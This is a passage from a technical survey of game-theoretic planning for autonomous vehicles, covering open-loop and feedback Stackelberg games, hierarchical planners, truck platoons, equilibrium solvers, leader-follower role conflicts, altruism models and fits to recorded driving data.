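The example uses feedback play, in which every player observes the current state before each action. In open-loop play, as *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) defines it, the players observe only the initial state and then choose their whole sequence of actions. When an AV leads an open-loop Stackelberg game, it commits to a complete plan, and the human responds to the whole plan.

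In the merging example, an open-loop AV commits to merging. A rational human who knows this eases off, because easing off gives the human a payoff of 0.3 and keeping speed gives −1. The AV then gets 1, whereas it would get 0 with a rational human in feedback play. The AV gains this advantage only if the human knows about the merge half a second before it begins. At a precision of 1, the AV expects 0.57 from its plan. If the human cannot see the plan and assumes that the AV will merge only into a gap, the AV gets −0.10 on average by merging regardless.

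Commitment helps leaders in other games too. In numerical simulations with one leader and many followers, *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Stackelberg Games* (2025) found that the leader generally did better in open-loop play, and the followers did better in feedback play. The difference between the two forms of play matters much less when two players have strictly opposed interests. Gupta (2025), in *More Information is Not Always Better*, proved that in a broad class of such games, the path of a local feedback equilibrium also satisfies the basic optimality conditions for an open-loop one. Drivers' interests are not strictly opposed, since both lose if they crash.

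Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had earlier developed a planner in which the human responds to the AV's whole plan (*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, 2016). They modelled the human as an optimal planner and estimated the human's rewards with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave. The AV then searched for the plan that would draw the most useful response. It merged in front of a human to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres by hand, and a user study suggested that the AV could change people's driving in the intended way. When the planner instead treated the human as a moving obstacle, the AV merged behind them.

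This planner looked only half a second ahead, as Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues note in *Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games*. A driver can often guess what another car will do in the next half-second, but an AV that assumes drivers can do this over several seconds can become overconfident.

To improve a plan, Sadigh's method calculates how the AV's total reward R changes with a small change in its planned controls u_A:

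dR/du_A = ∂R/∂u_A + (∂R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_A)

The first term on the right is the direct effect. The second, the influence term, is the effect through the human's best response, u_H*. If the AV moves slightly closer to the human's lane, the direct effect may be a loss of safety, but if the model predicts that the human will brake, the influence term may outweigh that loss. Fisac and colleagues' tactical planner normally left out the influence term. It improved the AV's plan while holding the human's predicted trajectory fixed, then updated the human's trajectory, and repeated the two steps.

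### The 2018 simulations

Fisac and colleagues tested their planner in simulation on a two-lane highway with one AV and one simulated human driver. Both had objectives that favored the left lane. The AV's objective also favored driving slightly faster than the human and being in front.

Fisac and colleagues built two versions of the strategic game. In the simpler one, the human always stays in the left lane. Its grid has 101 relative positions along the road, 17 positions of the AV across the road and 43 relative speeds, or 73,831 states in all. The other version lets the human change lanes, which adds the human's position across the road. To accommodate this extra dimension, they used a coarser grid of 75 × 12 × 12 × 21, or 226,800 states.

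| Scenario | Tactical planner alone | With strategic game, human stays in lane | With strategic game, human can change lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy merge: AV starts ahead in the right lane | Merges slowly | Merges quickly | Merges quickly |
| Hard merge: AV starts behind in the right lane | Overtakes but does not merge | Overtakes and merges in front | Overtakes and merges in front |
| Overtaking: AV starts behind in the same lane | Accelerates, then brakes and stays behind | Passes on the right and returns to the left lane | Drives up close behind the human, then passes on the left if the human moves over and on the right if not |

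The strategic game could have helped by letting the AV plan further ahead or by representing feedback. To separate these explanations, Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner to two seconds and started its search from several different trajectories. The extended planner was too slow for real-time use and still failed to overtake, even when the simulated human was given its plan.

In another test of this planner, the AV drove behind a human who kept a constant speed of 24 metres per second, about 86 kilometres per hour. The AV kept predicting that the human would accelerate out of its way, and had to brake abruptly to avoid a collision.

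The braking is good evidence against the open-loop assumption, because the AV had relied on the human reacting to its plan, and the human did not. The failure to overtake is weaker evidence. A two-second horizon is still much shorter than a five-second one, and the benefit of overtaking may take more than two seconds to appear, whatever the planner assumes about the human. Fisac and colleagues could not run an open-loop planner that looked further ahead, so they could not compare the two forms of play over equal horizons.

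The influence term sometimes made the hierarchical planner drive worse. With it, both versions of the planner moved into the left lane before they had passed the human in the hard merge, and the cars collided. The simpler version showed the same aggressive behaviour in the overtaking scenario. In other situations, the term made no difference. It also takes much more computation, so Fisac and colleagues concluded that it was better to omit the term in these scenarios.

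Even without the influence term, the AV did not always drive politely. One version tailgated the human to make them change lanes. In the overtaking scenario, the simpler version reached almost 40 metres per second, nearly 5 above its target. Fisac and colleagues argue that such behaviour depends on the rewards the designer chooses, which can include the comfort and safety of others. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) develops a formal measure of courtesy for this purpose and reports that courtesy also helps to explain recorded human driving.

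The AV's willingness to overtake also depended on the precision of the human model, which Fisac and colleagues call the inverse temperature. At a precision of 1, the AV overtook. Below 0.3, it stayed behind because the human seemed more likely to act unpredictably and dangerously. If, for example, the human's reward for making room is 3 higher than for blocking the AV, the model predicts blocking about 5% of the time at a precision of 1, but 29% at 0.3.

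In the right-turn game, lower precision made the AV bolder because the human's errors gave it more room. But errors leave the AV less room when it relies on the human to make way.

All these results come from a few scenarios with a single simulated human. That human correctly predicted the AV's movements over the next half-second, as the tactical planner assumed, so the simulations did not test what happens when a driver misreads the AV or looks away.

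### A truck platoon and a human driver

Stefansson and colleagues soon applied the same design to a platoon, a line of trucks that drive close together to reduce air resistance. Four simulated trucks drove in one lane of a two-lane highway, with a target gap of nine metres between them. A person drove a car past them using a keyboard. The truck closest behind the car planned its speed with a hierarchical game, and the others followed simpler rules.

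In one scenario, another car approached head-on in the human's lane, so the human had to squeeze in between two trucks. The truck with the hierarchical game predicted this, braked early and opened a wide gap. A truck with only the half-second planner began to brake when the human's car was already moving in. In one run with this planner, the human had to brake hard to reach the gap, and the truck almost hit the human's car.

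In the other scenario, the car approached an exit and the human had no urgent need to change lanes. The hierarchical planner closed the gap slightly, which saved fuel and discouraged the human from cutting in. If the human cut in anyway, both planners made room.

Looking several seconds ahead let the truck predict the human's emergency, but it opened the gap partly because Stefansson and colleagues had included in its rewards a large penalty for a collision between the human and the oncoming car. They warn that without this penalty, the truck might close the gap to block the human.

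The comparison is weakened because Stefansson and colleagues recorded the human's driving with the hierarchical planner and replayed it for the other planner. The human therefore could not react to the second truck, although the study was about interaction. Recordings made with the short-horizon planner led to similar behaviour, so the choice of recording is less likely to explain the result. But a live driver might have braked or steered away when the gap did not open.

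### The cost of a value for every state

Dynamic programming checks every combination of the two drivers' actions in every state. Stefansson and colleagues kept this manageable by using one grid for when the human is in the next lane and another for when the human is near a gap. With the grid sizes they report, each half-second step requires checking about 38 million combinations.

Fisac and colleagues calculated the values in advance and stored them in a table. The tactical planner can read the table quickly, and many processors can share the work of filling it because the states within a step do not depend on each other. But each table applies to only one road layout, one set of rewards and one level of precision, so an AV would need many tables to cover the situations it might meet.

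Adding vehicles is a much greater problem, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. If a third car's relative position, lane position and relative speed were added to the larger grid with the same spacing, the number of states would be multiplied by 75 × 12 × 21, or 18,900, to almost 4.3 billion. A fourth car would multiply it by 18,900 again.

Newer solvers avoid the grid by searching only near a set of trajectories. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one that keeps feedback play. The solver starts with a rough trajectory for each vehicle. Near these trajectories, it approximates the vehicles' motion with linear equations and their cost functions with quadratic ones. Backward recursion can solve this simpler game exactly, and the solution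 includes a rule for how each driver should react to small deviations. The solver then adjusts the trajectories and repeats the process.

The model by Khakpour and colleagues takes 2.1 seconds to solve a typical encounter. They built it for traffic simulation, where that delay is acceptable, but it is too slow for an AV that replans every second.

Different passing orders can be different equilibria, and another drawback of the local search is that it may settle on whichever one is closest to its starting guess. Dynamic programming compares all the options on its grid, so it doesn't depend on a starting guess.

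Other solvers are fast enough for an AV. Several compute a generalised Nash equilibrium, which also respects shared constraints, such as the rule that two cars cannot occupy the same space. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) reports typical planning times below 130 milliseconds for four miniature race cars. *PDO-Split* (2026) reports times below 200 milliseconds for eight, though its solver was slower in simulated tests that started with the cars very close together. This is a concern for road traffic because an AV most needs an answer when vehicles are close.

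Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery*, still describe speed as a bottleneck and control of more than four vehicles as elusive. They also warn that some fast solvers can stop at a point that passes the first mathematical test for an equilibrium but is not one, so a player could still gain by deviating.

In the race-car experiments, one solver planned for all the cars and each car then followed its assigned trajectory, whereas an AV on a road controls only itself.

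An AV can also spread the solver's iterations across successive planning moments instead of finishing the whole calculation at each one, as Liu and Liu (2026) show in *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations*. Their method ran in real time in a simulated intersection. It requires a potential game, in which any change that benefits one player also improves a single function shared by all, so it does not suit every conflict between drivers.

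Designers can also make the game smaller. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) covers one AV overtaking one human. Its method uses a Stackelberg game only to plan the AV's sideways movement and predict how the human will change speed. The method runs in real time, but only for that manoeuvre.

More recent work still adds a long-term value to a short plan, but without the grids. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) learns the values from data and applies them at every point of the short plan as well as at its end. Its vehicle drives off-road without other drivers, so the values need not account for their reactions. For racing, *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing* (2026) trains a strategic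 layer by trial and error to choose defensive positions, and a short-horizon controller then steers the car towards them.

### Learned models of other drivers

The early planners described the human with a few rewards. Modern prediction models learn from large sets of recorded driving and forecast ordinary traffic far more accurately, but most planners use the forecasts only to discard unsafe plans. In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use a learned model to supply the other drivers' options in a game. They call their planner BIBeR, for Bayesian Iterative Best Response.

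The learned model proposes five trajectories for each nearby vehicle, with a probability for each, and a separate program proposes 128 for the AV. All of them last four seconds. BIBeR then goes through the vehicles in turn and changes the weight w of each trajectory:

new w = old w × exp(c × R)

The score R rewards progress and comfort and penalises trajectories that come too close to those the other vehicles are likely to follow. After ten rounds, the AV takes its best trajectory.

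The number c, between 0 and 1, measures confidence in the game's predictions for that vehicle. If one trajectory scores 2 points more than another, a round multiplies the higher-scoring one's relative weight by 7.4 when c is 1, but by only 1.2 when c is 0.1. BIBeR lowers c if the vehicle's recent movements fit the original forecast better than the game's prediction. So an AV that expected another driver to yield, but sees no sign of it, returns to a more cautious plan. In tests, this improved the safety margin most in dense lane changes.

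Distelzweig and colleagues compared BIBeR with a simpler planner that considered the same proposals for the AV but assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant velocity. In 30 lane changes among simulated drivers trained on real traffic, BIBeR scored 70.0 and the simpler planner 63.4. When a simple car-following formula controlled the other vehicles in the lane changes, a version of BIBeR adapted to such traffic scored 84.5 and the simpler planner 84.1. In 1,118 mostly routine scenarios, BIBeR scored slightly lower than the simpler planner, 87.4 against 88.5. The measured benefit of planning with a game thus depends heavily on how the simulated drivers react. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications on driving with several interacting vehicles and found that evaluation still relies mainly on simulation, selected benchmarks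 and offline tests.

BIBeR's score on a set of 80 difficult scenarios fell from 55.6 to 49.4 when Distelzweig and colleagues used a more sophisticated prediction model that forecasts all the vehicles together. A joint forecast already fixes who yields to whom, so little is left to resolve in the game, whereas forecasting each vehicle separately keeps several possibilities open.

The game adds little computation. Planning took 172 milliseconds without best-response rounds and 257 with ten, and the first round brought nearly all the improvement. But BIBeR lacks the feedback play that Fisac and colleagues considered essential. Each option is a complete four-second trajectory, so a driver in the game cannot wait to see what the other does before choosing. The AV can react only by replanning, and the benchmark requires a new plan every 100 milliseconds, which is less time than BIBeR takes to make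 one.

Khakpour and colleagues kept feedback play and learned the drivers' preferences instead. They fitted ten parameters to each of 819 recorded vehicles, including a perception delay of up to three seconds. They could not determine one of the most important parameters from the recordings, the weight a driver places on avoiding a predicted conflict with crossing traffic. In ordinary driving, vehicles seldom come close enough for this weight to matter, so very different values reproduced the recorded trajectories almost equally well.

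The weight did matter when Khakpour and colleagues simulated conflicts tighter than any in the recordings. With the fitted parameters, 43% of these conflicts ended in a collision. None did after the team based the conflict and steering weights on safety and comfort targets and added a stiffer penalty for contact between vehicles.

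## Who leads and who follows

A planner that treats an encounter as a Stackelberg game has to assign the role of leader to somebody. In the right-turn matrix, that choice decides who goes first. If the straight-through car leads, it speeds up and the turning car stops. If the turning car leads, its driver considers how the other car would respond to each action:

- If it stops, the straight-through car speeds up, and the leader gets 0.6.
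- If it makes a rolling stop, the straight-through car speeds up, and the leader gets 0.4.
- If it proceeds, the straight-through car slows down, and the leader gets 1.

The turning car therefore proceeds and the other car slows down. Both drivers would rather lead, but each controls only their own behaviour, so four combinations of roles are possible.

| Turning driver | Straight-through driver | Actions | Utilities |
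|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Leads | Stop, speed up | turning 0.6, straight 0.75 |
| Leads | Follows | Proceed, slow down | turning 1, straight 0.2 |
| Leads | Leads | Proceed, speed up | turning −1, straight −1 |
| Follows | Follows | Stop, slow down | turning 0, straight 0.1 |

When both drivers act as leaders, they crash because each expects the other to adapt. Two drivers who both act as followers hold back, and the encounter becomes a deadlock if they keep doing so. In both cases, each driver has solved the game correctly, but the two have assumed different assignments of roles.

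Sarkar notes that a Stackelberg game requires both players to know their roles before the game begins. They must also accept those roles, since a driver who knows that the other car expects to lead may still try to go first. When it is unclear who leads, as in the right turn on red, Sarkar and Czarnecki use a simultaneous game instead, but that leaves two equilibria to choose between. Naming a leader doesn't remove this difficulty, because choosing between leading and following is a game with the same payoffs.

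Who leads matters only when the drivers prefer different outcomes. In Sarkar's left-turn example, whichever driver led would choose the same outcome, so a disagreement about who leads would do no harm.

### When both cars take the same role

In *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) use "conflict" to mean that players arrive at different equilibria because they have not agreed on who leads. They simulated two cars side by side on a highway. Car 1 had to move into car 2's lane, either ahead of car 2 or behind it, while car 2 could yield or continue.

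Each car planned four seconds ahead and replanned every 0.4 seconds. It calculated the best trajectories for both cars under the equilibrium it assumed, then followed only its own. If both cars assumed the same equilibrium, the trajectory each calculated for the other matched what the other did. If they assumed different equilibria, a car could plan a collision-free trajectory and still collide, because the other car was not in its predicted position.

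Geary and colleagues varied the starting positions by up to 6.9 metres (one and a half car lengths) and recorded how long the cars took to complete their manoeuvres. They counted a failed run, such as one where the cars collided or both got stuck, as the maximum of 10 seconds.

| Roles | Actions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Car 2 leads, car 1 follows | Merge behind, continue | 4.87 s |
| Car 1 leads, car 2 follows | Merge ahead, yield | 6.25 s |
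| Both lead | Merge ahead, continue | 9.89 s |
| Both follow | Merge behind, yield | 10.0 s |

When both cars followed, they never completed the task, and when both led, they almost always failed to complete it safely. Replanning did not help, because the cars revised their trajectories but kept their assumptions about who led. Even when the cars agreed on roles, they sometimes collided if car 2 started in front and car 1 tried to merge ahead of it.

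Kataria and colleagues tested role conflict on one-tenth-scale model cars. The tests were hardware-in-the-loop, meaning the planner ran on the car's onboard computer and had to work with real sensors and motors. With one leader and one follower, the leader crossed first and the follower yielded. Two leaders collided, and two followers both stopped. Two cars that used a Nash planner and started at equal distances from the crossing also stopped and stayed there, but when one started 20 centimetres closer, they settled on an order.

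In an earlier numerical simulation of two leaders, Kataria and colleagues reported that one car yielded. They attribute the different result in the physical test to errors in the cars' estimates of their positions and speeds. But the simulated cars must have overlapped, because the reported minimum distance between their centres was 2.3 centimetres, and even a one-tenth-scale car is much wider than that. The simulation therefore gives little reason to think that two leaders would be safe even with perfect sensors.

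Kataria and colleagues also tested cars that did not react to the AV. When the other car drove through at constant speed, the AV yielded, even as leader, because the predicted penalty for a collision outweighed the benefit of going first. So a leader can give way if it is clearly about to hit something. Two leaders that start level and from rest don't get this early warning, because each predicts that the other still has time to stop.

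In another test, the other car approached quickly and then braked. An AV acting as leader went ahead once the way was clear, but an AV acting as follower or using the Nash planner stayed where it was. The wrong role can therefore also make an AV miss a gap that another driver has left for it.

### Altruism as a remedy

Geary and colleagues see two ways out of conflict. The players can settle their roles before the game, or the payoffs can be such that both players reach the same equilibrium whoever leads. They pursue the second by having drivers care about each other's payoffs. Driver i has an altruism coefficient αᵢ between 0 and 1 and values an outcome at

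rᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)uᵢ + αᵢu₋ᵢ.

In the right-turn matrix, the turning driver prefers to give way if α is above 0.42, and the straight-through driver prefers to give way if α is above 0.58. Two drivers with an α of 0.5 would therefore agree that the straight-through car goes first. Two selfish drivers would still both go, and two very altruistic drivers would both wait.

To compare methods, Geary and colleagues use the area of conflict, the share of possible pairs of altruism coefficients that lead to conflict. In their lane change, going first is worth 1 to either driver and going second is worth 0. Without altruism, the area is 100%. Altruism reduces it to 50%, because the drivers then conflict only when both coefficients are below one half or both are above it.

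They reduce this to 38.6% with augmented altruism, in which drivers also take into account how altruistic the other is. Each driver's value then includes the other driver's altruistic value r₋ᵢ instead of the plain utility u₋ᵢ. Solving the two equations together gives

rᵢ = [(1 − αᵢ)uᵢ + αᵢ(1 − α₋ᵢ)u₋ᵢ] / (1 − αᵢα₋ᵢ).

An earlier simulation by Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, gave similar proportions. Of 25 pairs of coefficients, 13 led to conflict under ordinary altruism and 9 under the augmented form.

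Augmented altruism leads to fewer conflicts overall but makes the more dangerous kind, in which both drivers insist on going first, more common. These conflicts cover 25% of the pairs with ordinary altruism and 38.6% with the augmented form. In this lane change, the augmented formula prevents standstills because it never makes both drivers yield, so in every remaining conflict both insist. Suppose both drivers have a coefficient of 0.9. Leaving out the common divisor, each values going first at 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and letting the other go first at 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09, so both go. The same happens whenever the two coefficients are equal and below 1, as they would be for two AVs with identical software.

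An altruism coefficient also has to describe real people to be useful, since an AV can set only its own. Geary and colleagues had 11 participants steer a simulated car with a keyboard in more than 1,400 short lane-change encounters with an AV. They asked participants to drive either considerately or as if in a rush. Considerate participants let the AV go first. Those in a rush ended up ahead of a considerate AV and crashed into an aggressive one. These results show that people can follow such instructions, but they are weak evidence of how altruistic drivers are without them.

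A second experiment is more informative about roles. Participants had to change lanes after hearing that the AV was more or less aggressive, or more or less passive, than they were. The AV behaved the same way each time. Participants merged behind an AV they believed to be more aggressive than themselves and ahead of one they believed to be less aggressive. Geary and colleagues take this as support for augmented altruism, because the drivers' choices depended on the other car's supposed attitude, but a purely selfish driver would do the same, since it makes sense to follow someone who intends to lead. The experiment does show that drivers choose their role partly from what they expect of the other car, so a planner cannot treat the role as a fixed trait.

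### Who changes speed first in recorded traffic

Two drivers in a simultaneous game should change their behaviour at about the same time, whereas in a leader-follower game the follower should change after the leader. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for these patterns in 11,879 encounters between pairs of vehicles, taken from six public datasets that cover highways, intersections, roundabouts and city streets.

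To find the encounters, they first looked for pairs of vehicles whose paths brought them close together. For merging and crossing paths, the vehicles had to reach the shared area within a second of each other. At least one vehicle also had to vary its speed much more than it normally did. They then measured the timing in three steps:

1. For each vehicle, they calculated a reference speed, which is how fast it would have travelled along its route if it had slowed only for features such as curves and stop lines.
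2. They set the onset of a change at the moment when the actual speed began to differ from the reference by more than 0.3 metres per second, provided that the difference lasted at least 400 milliseconds.
3. They called an encounter concurrent if the changes of both vehicles fell within 400 milliseconds of each other, and sequential if one vehicle clearly changed before the other. If only one vehicle changed, the encounter was one-sided.

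For sequential encounters, they also checked whether the order lasted, counting it as stable if it reversed at most once. The table gives the lowest and highest shares among the datasets.

| Type of encounter | Number | Concurrent | Sequential | Stable order, among sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following in the same lane | 6,313 | 45–52% | 41–55% | 80–100% |
| Merging | 3,296 | 44–59% | 34–48% | 81–97% |
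| Crossing or opposing paths | 2,270 | 34–55% | 34–53% | 83–96% |

Sequential and concurrent changes are both common in every type of encounter. The highest sequential share and the stable share of 100% both come from a single group of about a dozen encounters, but the other groups support the same conclusion. The layout of the road doesn't determine which pattern is more common. For crossing paths, sequential changes outnumbered concurrent ones by 53% to 34% in a dataset of roundabouts, while concurrent changes outnumbered sequential ones by 55% to 34% in the nuPlan dataset of city driving. A planner that always assumes one kind of game will therefore often assume the wrong timing.

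Li and colleagues also tested whether a change by one vehicle drew a response from the other. They looked for a new and sustained change in the second vehicle's speed within two seconds of the start of the first vehicle's change. On average across the datasets, about 41% of the pairs they could assess showed such a response, ranging from 27% in the Waymo dataset to 48% in highD, a dataset of German highways.

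This figure covers only pairs in which the second vehicle either responded to the first or had already begun to change before it. The latter make up the other 59%. The figure leaves out pairs in which the second vehicle did not respond at all, so it does not measure how many drivers ignored each other. The calculation also seems to count each encounter in both directions. If so, an encounter in which car B reacts to car A adds one pair with a response (A to B) and one without (B to A), because A had already changed. The share of responses could then hardly exceed 50%, even if every second driver reacted to the first.

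About 64% of the responses began within 400 milliseconds. Drivers usually need longer than that to react to another car's unexpected braking, so many of these responses may reflect anticipation or something both drivers saw, such as a queue ahead.

### Why timing does not reveal the game

Li and colleagues caution that their evidence concerns visible behaviour and does not establish what drivers knew, what they wanted or which strategies they used. One reason is that a speed change becomes measurable only after the driver has decided to make it, and the delay is longer when the driver brakes gently. If two drivers start braking at the same instant, one at 3 metres per second squared and the other at 0.5, the first driver's speed differs from the reference by 0.3 metres per second after 0.1 seconds and the second driver's after 0.6 seconds. This half-second gap exceeds the tolerance, so the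 encounter counts as sequential even though the drivers acted at the same time.

Conversely, a driver may see another car's indicator, or notice it drifting towards the lane marking, and adjust before that car's speed changes. The encounter then looks concurrent, or even appears to have the opposite order, although one driver was responding to the other. Li and colleagues measured only speed, not steering, lights, gaze or gestures.

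Even knowing which driver acted first is not enough to identify the leader. If the straight-through car slows down and the turning car then pulls out, the straight-through driver acted first, but may have either offered the gap freely or given way as a follower, expecting the turning car to go regardless. The speeds are the same in both cases, but a driver who gave way as a follower would have behaved differently if the turning car had clearly been waiting.

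The leader in a game need not be the first to change speed or cross. The recordings therefore support using more than one kind of game, but an AV cannot determine from them which role it has in an upcoming encounter.

### Right of way

The simplest way to decide who leads is to follow the traffic rules. According to Geary and Gouk, the order is known at intersections where vehicles enter in order of arrival or signals control traffic. But in a lane merge, drivers have to agree on an order as they go.

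A rule based on arrival can also leave it undecided who leads until the cars are close to the crossing. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, simulate an intersection where the first car to reach a line 6.5 metres before the crossing point has right of way. Both cars have a reason to speed up until one of them reaches the line. A rule that depends only on the road layout, such as priority for traffic already on the main road, doesn't create this incentive.

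### Inferring the leader from motion

Where no rule applies, or the other driver may not follow the rule that does, an AV can try to infer whether the other driver is a leader or a follower. He and colleagues assume that a follower doesn't know what the leader will do and therefore uses maxmin, while a leader expects the other driver to do this and chooses the best response.

This changes the outcomes in the right-turn matrix. If the straight-through car leads, it speeds up, and the turning car makes a rolling stop instead of stopping. If both drivers are cautious followers, they avoid a standstill by reaching the maxmin outcome, (rolling stop, slow down), instead of (stop, slow down). If both lead, they still crash.

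At each step, the AV predicts where the other car should be if its driver is leading and where it should be if its driver is following. It then compares both predictions with what it observes and updates the probability of each role by Bayes' rule:

P(role | observations so far) ∝ P(latest observation | role) × P(role | earlier observations).

He and colleagues assume that the prediction errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose the AV predicts a speed of 10 metres per second for a leader and 9 for a follower, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and considers both roles equally likely. If it then observes 9.3 metres per second, the probability that the other driver is following rises from 50% to 69%. A second observation with the same errors would raise it to 83%. The inference works only if leaders and followers behave differently enough, and they may drive alike early in an encounter,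 when the AV most needs to know the other driver's role.

He et al. extend earlier models in which each driver's role stayed fixed. In their model, the human also makes inferences about the AV and tends to take the complementary role, so an AV that appears to be leading makes the human more likely to follow. The AV plans in two stages. The human keeps their current role during the first stage and may change it at the start of the second, depending on how the AV has moved. With two possible roles in each stage, the AV considers four sequences of roles and chooses the trajectory with the highest expected reward, while keeping the predicted probability of a collision below a limit.

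This lets the AV influence the human's role as well as estimate it. In the simulated intersection, it could get the human to yield while meeting the safety limit. The limit is only as reliable as the AV's model of how people change roles, and a given person may not behave as the model predicts. An AV that wrongly expects its movements to make the human a follower faces the same risk as any other AV that wrongly assumes it leads. The collisions caused by the influence term in Fisac and colleagues' planner also came from relying on a human reaction.

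Two AVs that both use this method could also keep switching roles at the same time. If both start as leaders, each will infer that the other is leading. If both then switch to following, each may infer that it should switch back. He and colleagues have drivers change roles only with some probability, which can break the symmetry because sooner or later one car is likely to switch while the other does not.

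A Stackelberg follower is supposed to see the leader's action before choosing, which is difficult on the road even when drivers agree on their roles, because both cars are always moving. *TSC* (2026) addresses this by having each simulated vehicle predict the actions of the neighbours it treats as leaders, since it cannot observe those actions when it decides. The vehicles learn by trial and error, and the paper describes the result as a biased but workable approximation of a Stackelberg game. In the right-turn matrix, a turning driver who accepts the role of follower but wrongly predicts that the leader will slow down proceeds and gets −1.

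### Choosing the best order

A central authority can remove the disagreement by assigning the roles. Hu, Dragotto and colleagues (2024), in *Who Plays First?*, search for the order of play that maximizes the players' total utility. In the right-turn matrix, the utilities add up to 1.35 if the straight-through car leads and 1.2 if the turning car does, so the authority would let the straight-through car lead.

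The number of possible orders grows from 24 for four players to 40,320 for eight. Planning for any given order is fairly simple. The first player plans a trajectory, the second plans one that avoids the first, and so on. To avoid checking every order, the algorithm builds the order one player at a time. Players not yet placed in the order ignore possible collisions with one another, so the total cost is normally lower than it will be once everyone is placed. If this cost is already higher than that of the best complete order found so far, the algorithm discards every order that begins the same way. It also skips deciding which of two players plans first if their trajectories don't conflict.

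This search is guaranteed to find the best order only if the trajectory planner always finds the best trajectories. The fast planner in the experiments finds only locally optimal trajectories, so the chosen order may be slightly worse than the best one.

Hu and colleagues compared methods in simulations of aircraft on collision courses, with 100 random starting positions for each number of aircraft. They measured how long it took for the last aircraft to arrive.

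| Method | Four aircraft | Six aircraft | Runs over 55 s with six aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised order | 20.4 s | 22.2 s | 2% |
| First come, first served | 25.8 s | 31.8 s | 9% |
| Random order | 25.0 s | 33.6 s | 20% |
| Approximate Nash equilibrium, no order | 44.5 s | 50.9 s | 96% |

Even a random order was much faster than no order, and with four aircraft it did about as well as first come, first served. Having an order that everyone accepts apparently mattered more than finding the best one. But some of the difference may come from the software, because the Nash method used a different solver from the other three.

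Hu and colleagues also coordinated four miniature trucks at a model roundabout. A desktop computer chose the order and sent it to the trucks, and each truck broadcast its planned trajectory. At one point the computer made a truck give way to two others that were about to enter the roundabout. This went against common traffic rules but saved the fleet time overall. On a public road, a human driver behind that truck would not expect it to yield there.

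The method suits fleets under one operator, such as delivery vehicles, better than mixed traffic, because every vehicle must receive the order of play, accept it and share its plans. Human drivers do not receive such an order and have no reason to accept one that puts them last. The method also covers only games in which the players affect each other through the risk of collision.

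## Which models fit recorded human driving

Recordings of ordinary traffic can show which solution concept comes closest to what drivers do. Sarkar and Czarnecki used a drone to film 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, at midday. A commercial service extracted their paths, and the researchers added the lanes, the state of the traffic lights and each vehicle's manoeuvre.

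They set up a new game every second for each vehicle turning left or right, which produced 12,526 games, many of them for successive moments of the same turn. The other players were the vehicles in lanes that crossed the turning vehicle's path and the vehicles directly ahead of those. Drivers could choose from up to nine manoeuvres, such as proceeding with the turn, waiting for oncoming traffic or following another car into the intersection, each in a normal and an aggressive version.

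### Measuring the utility a driver gave up

Sarkar and Czarnecki score a model by calculating how much utility the driver lost by not following the model's solution. The loss is zero if the driver did what the model predicted. They use the same calculation for errors around a Nash equilibrium.

The losses are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and large ones rare. The mean is 1/λ, where λ is the precision, so an average loss of 0.05 corresponds to a precision of 20. A regression allows the precision to vary with factors such as the vehicle's speed and the traffic lights.

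This precision is not interchangeable with the one in the logit formula. Suppose three drivers in the right-turn matrix each face a car that speeds up. Two stop, which is the best response, and one makes a rolling stop, for a loss of 0.2. The average loss is 0.067, so the exponential method gives a precision of 15. At that precision, the logit formula predicts a rolling stop in only 5% of encounters, although a third of these drivers made one. Fitting the logit formula directly gives a precision of about 3.8. The two differ because the exponential distribution allows a loss of any size, whereas a driver with three actions can lose only 0, 0.2 or 1.6. Sarkar and Czarnecki's method does have the advantage of working even though the available manoeuvres change from moment to moment.

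They compare models in two further ways. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, measures how well a model fits the data it was fitted to, with a penalty for complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed choices. A lower AIC is better. The held-out likelihood tests prediction instead. Sarkar and Czarnecki fitted each model to a random three quarters of the data, calculated the likelihood of the remaining quarter, and repeated this 30 times. If they split the data by game and not by vehicle, one second of a turn could be in the fitting data and the next second in the test data, which would make the test easier.

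All three measures depend on the size of the payoffs. Suppose two models predict the same manoeuvres, but the differences between payoffs are half as large in one as in the other. That model's losses are then half as large, its estimated precision is twice as high, and its log-likelihood is 0.69 higher per decision, although it predicts drivers no better. The actual models differ in the trajectories they include and in the rule that turns those trajectories into cell values, so their payoffs may well have different ranges.

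### Two comparisons with different winners

Sarkar and Czarnecki's 2021 paper compared 25 models and favoured pure Nash equilibrium with quantal errors. Sarkar's 2022 thesis compared 30, but the best model there was one in which drivers believe everyone else will obey the traffic rules and choose a noisy best response to that belief.

| | 2021 paper | 2022 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 25 | 30 |
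| Best kind of model | Nash with quantal errors | Response to belief in rule-following |
| AIC of its two best versions | −268 and −264 | −225 and −196 |
| AIC of the Nash models with errors | −268 at best | −103 to −30 |

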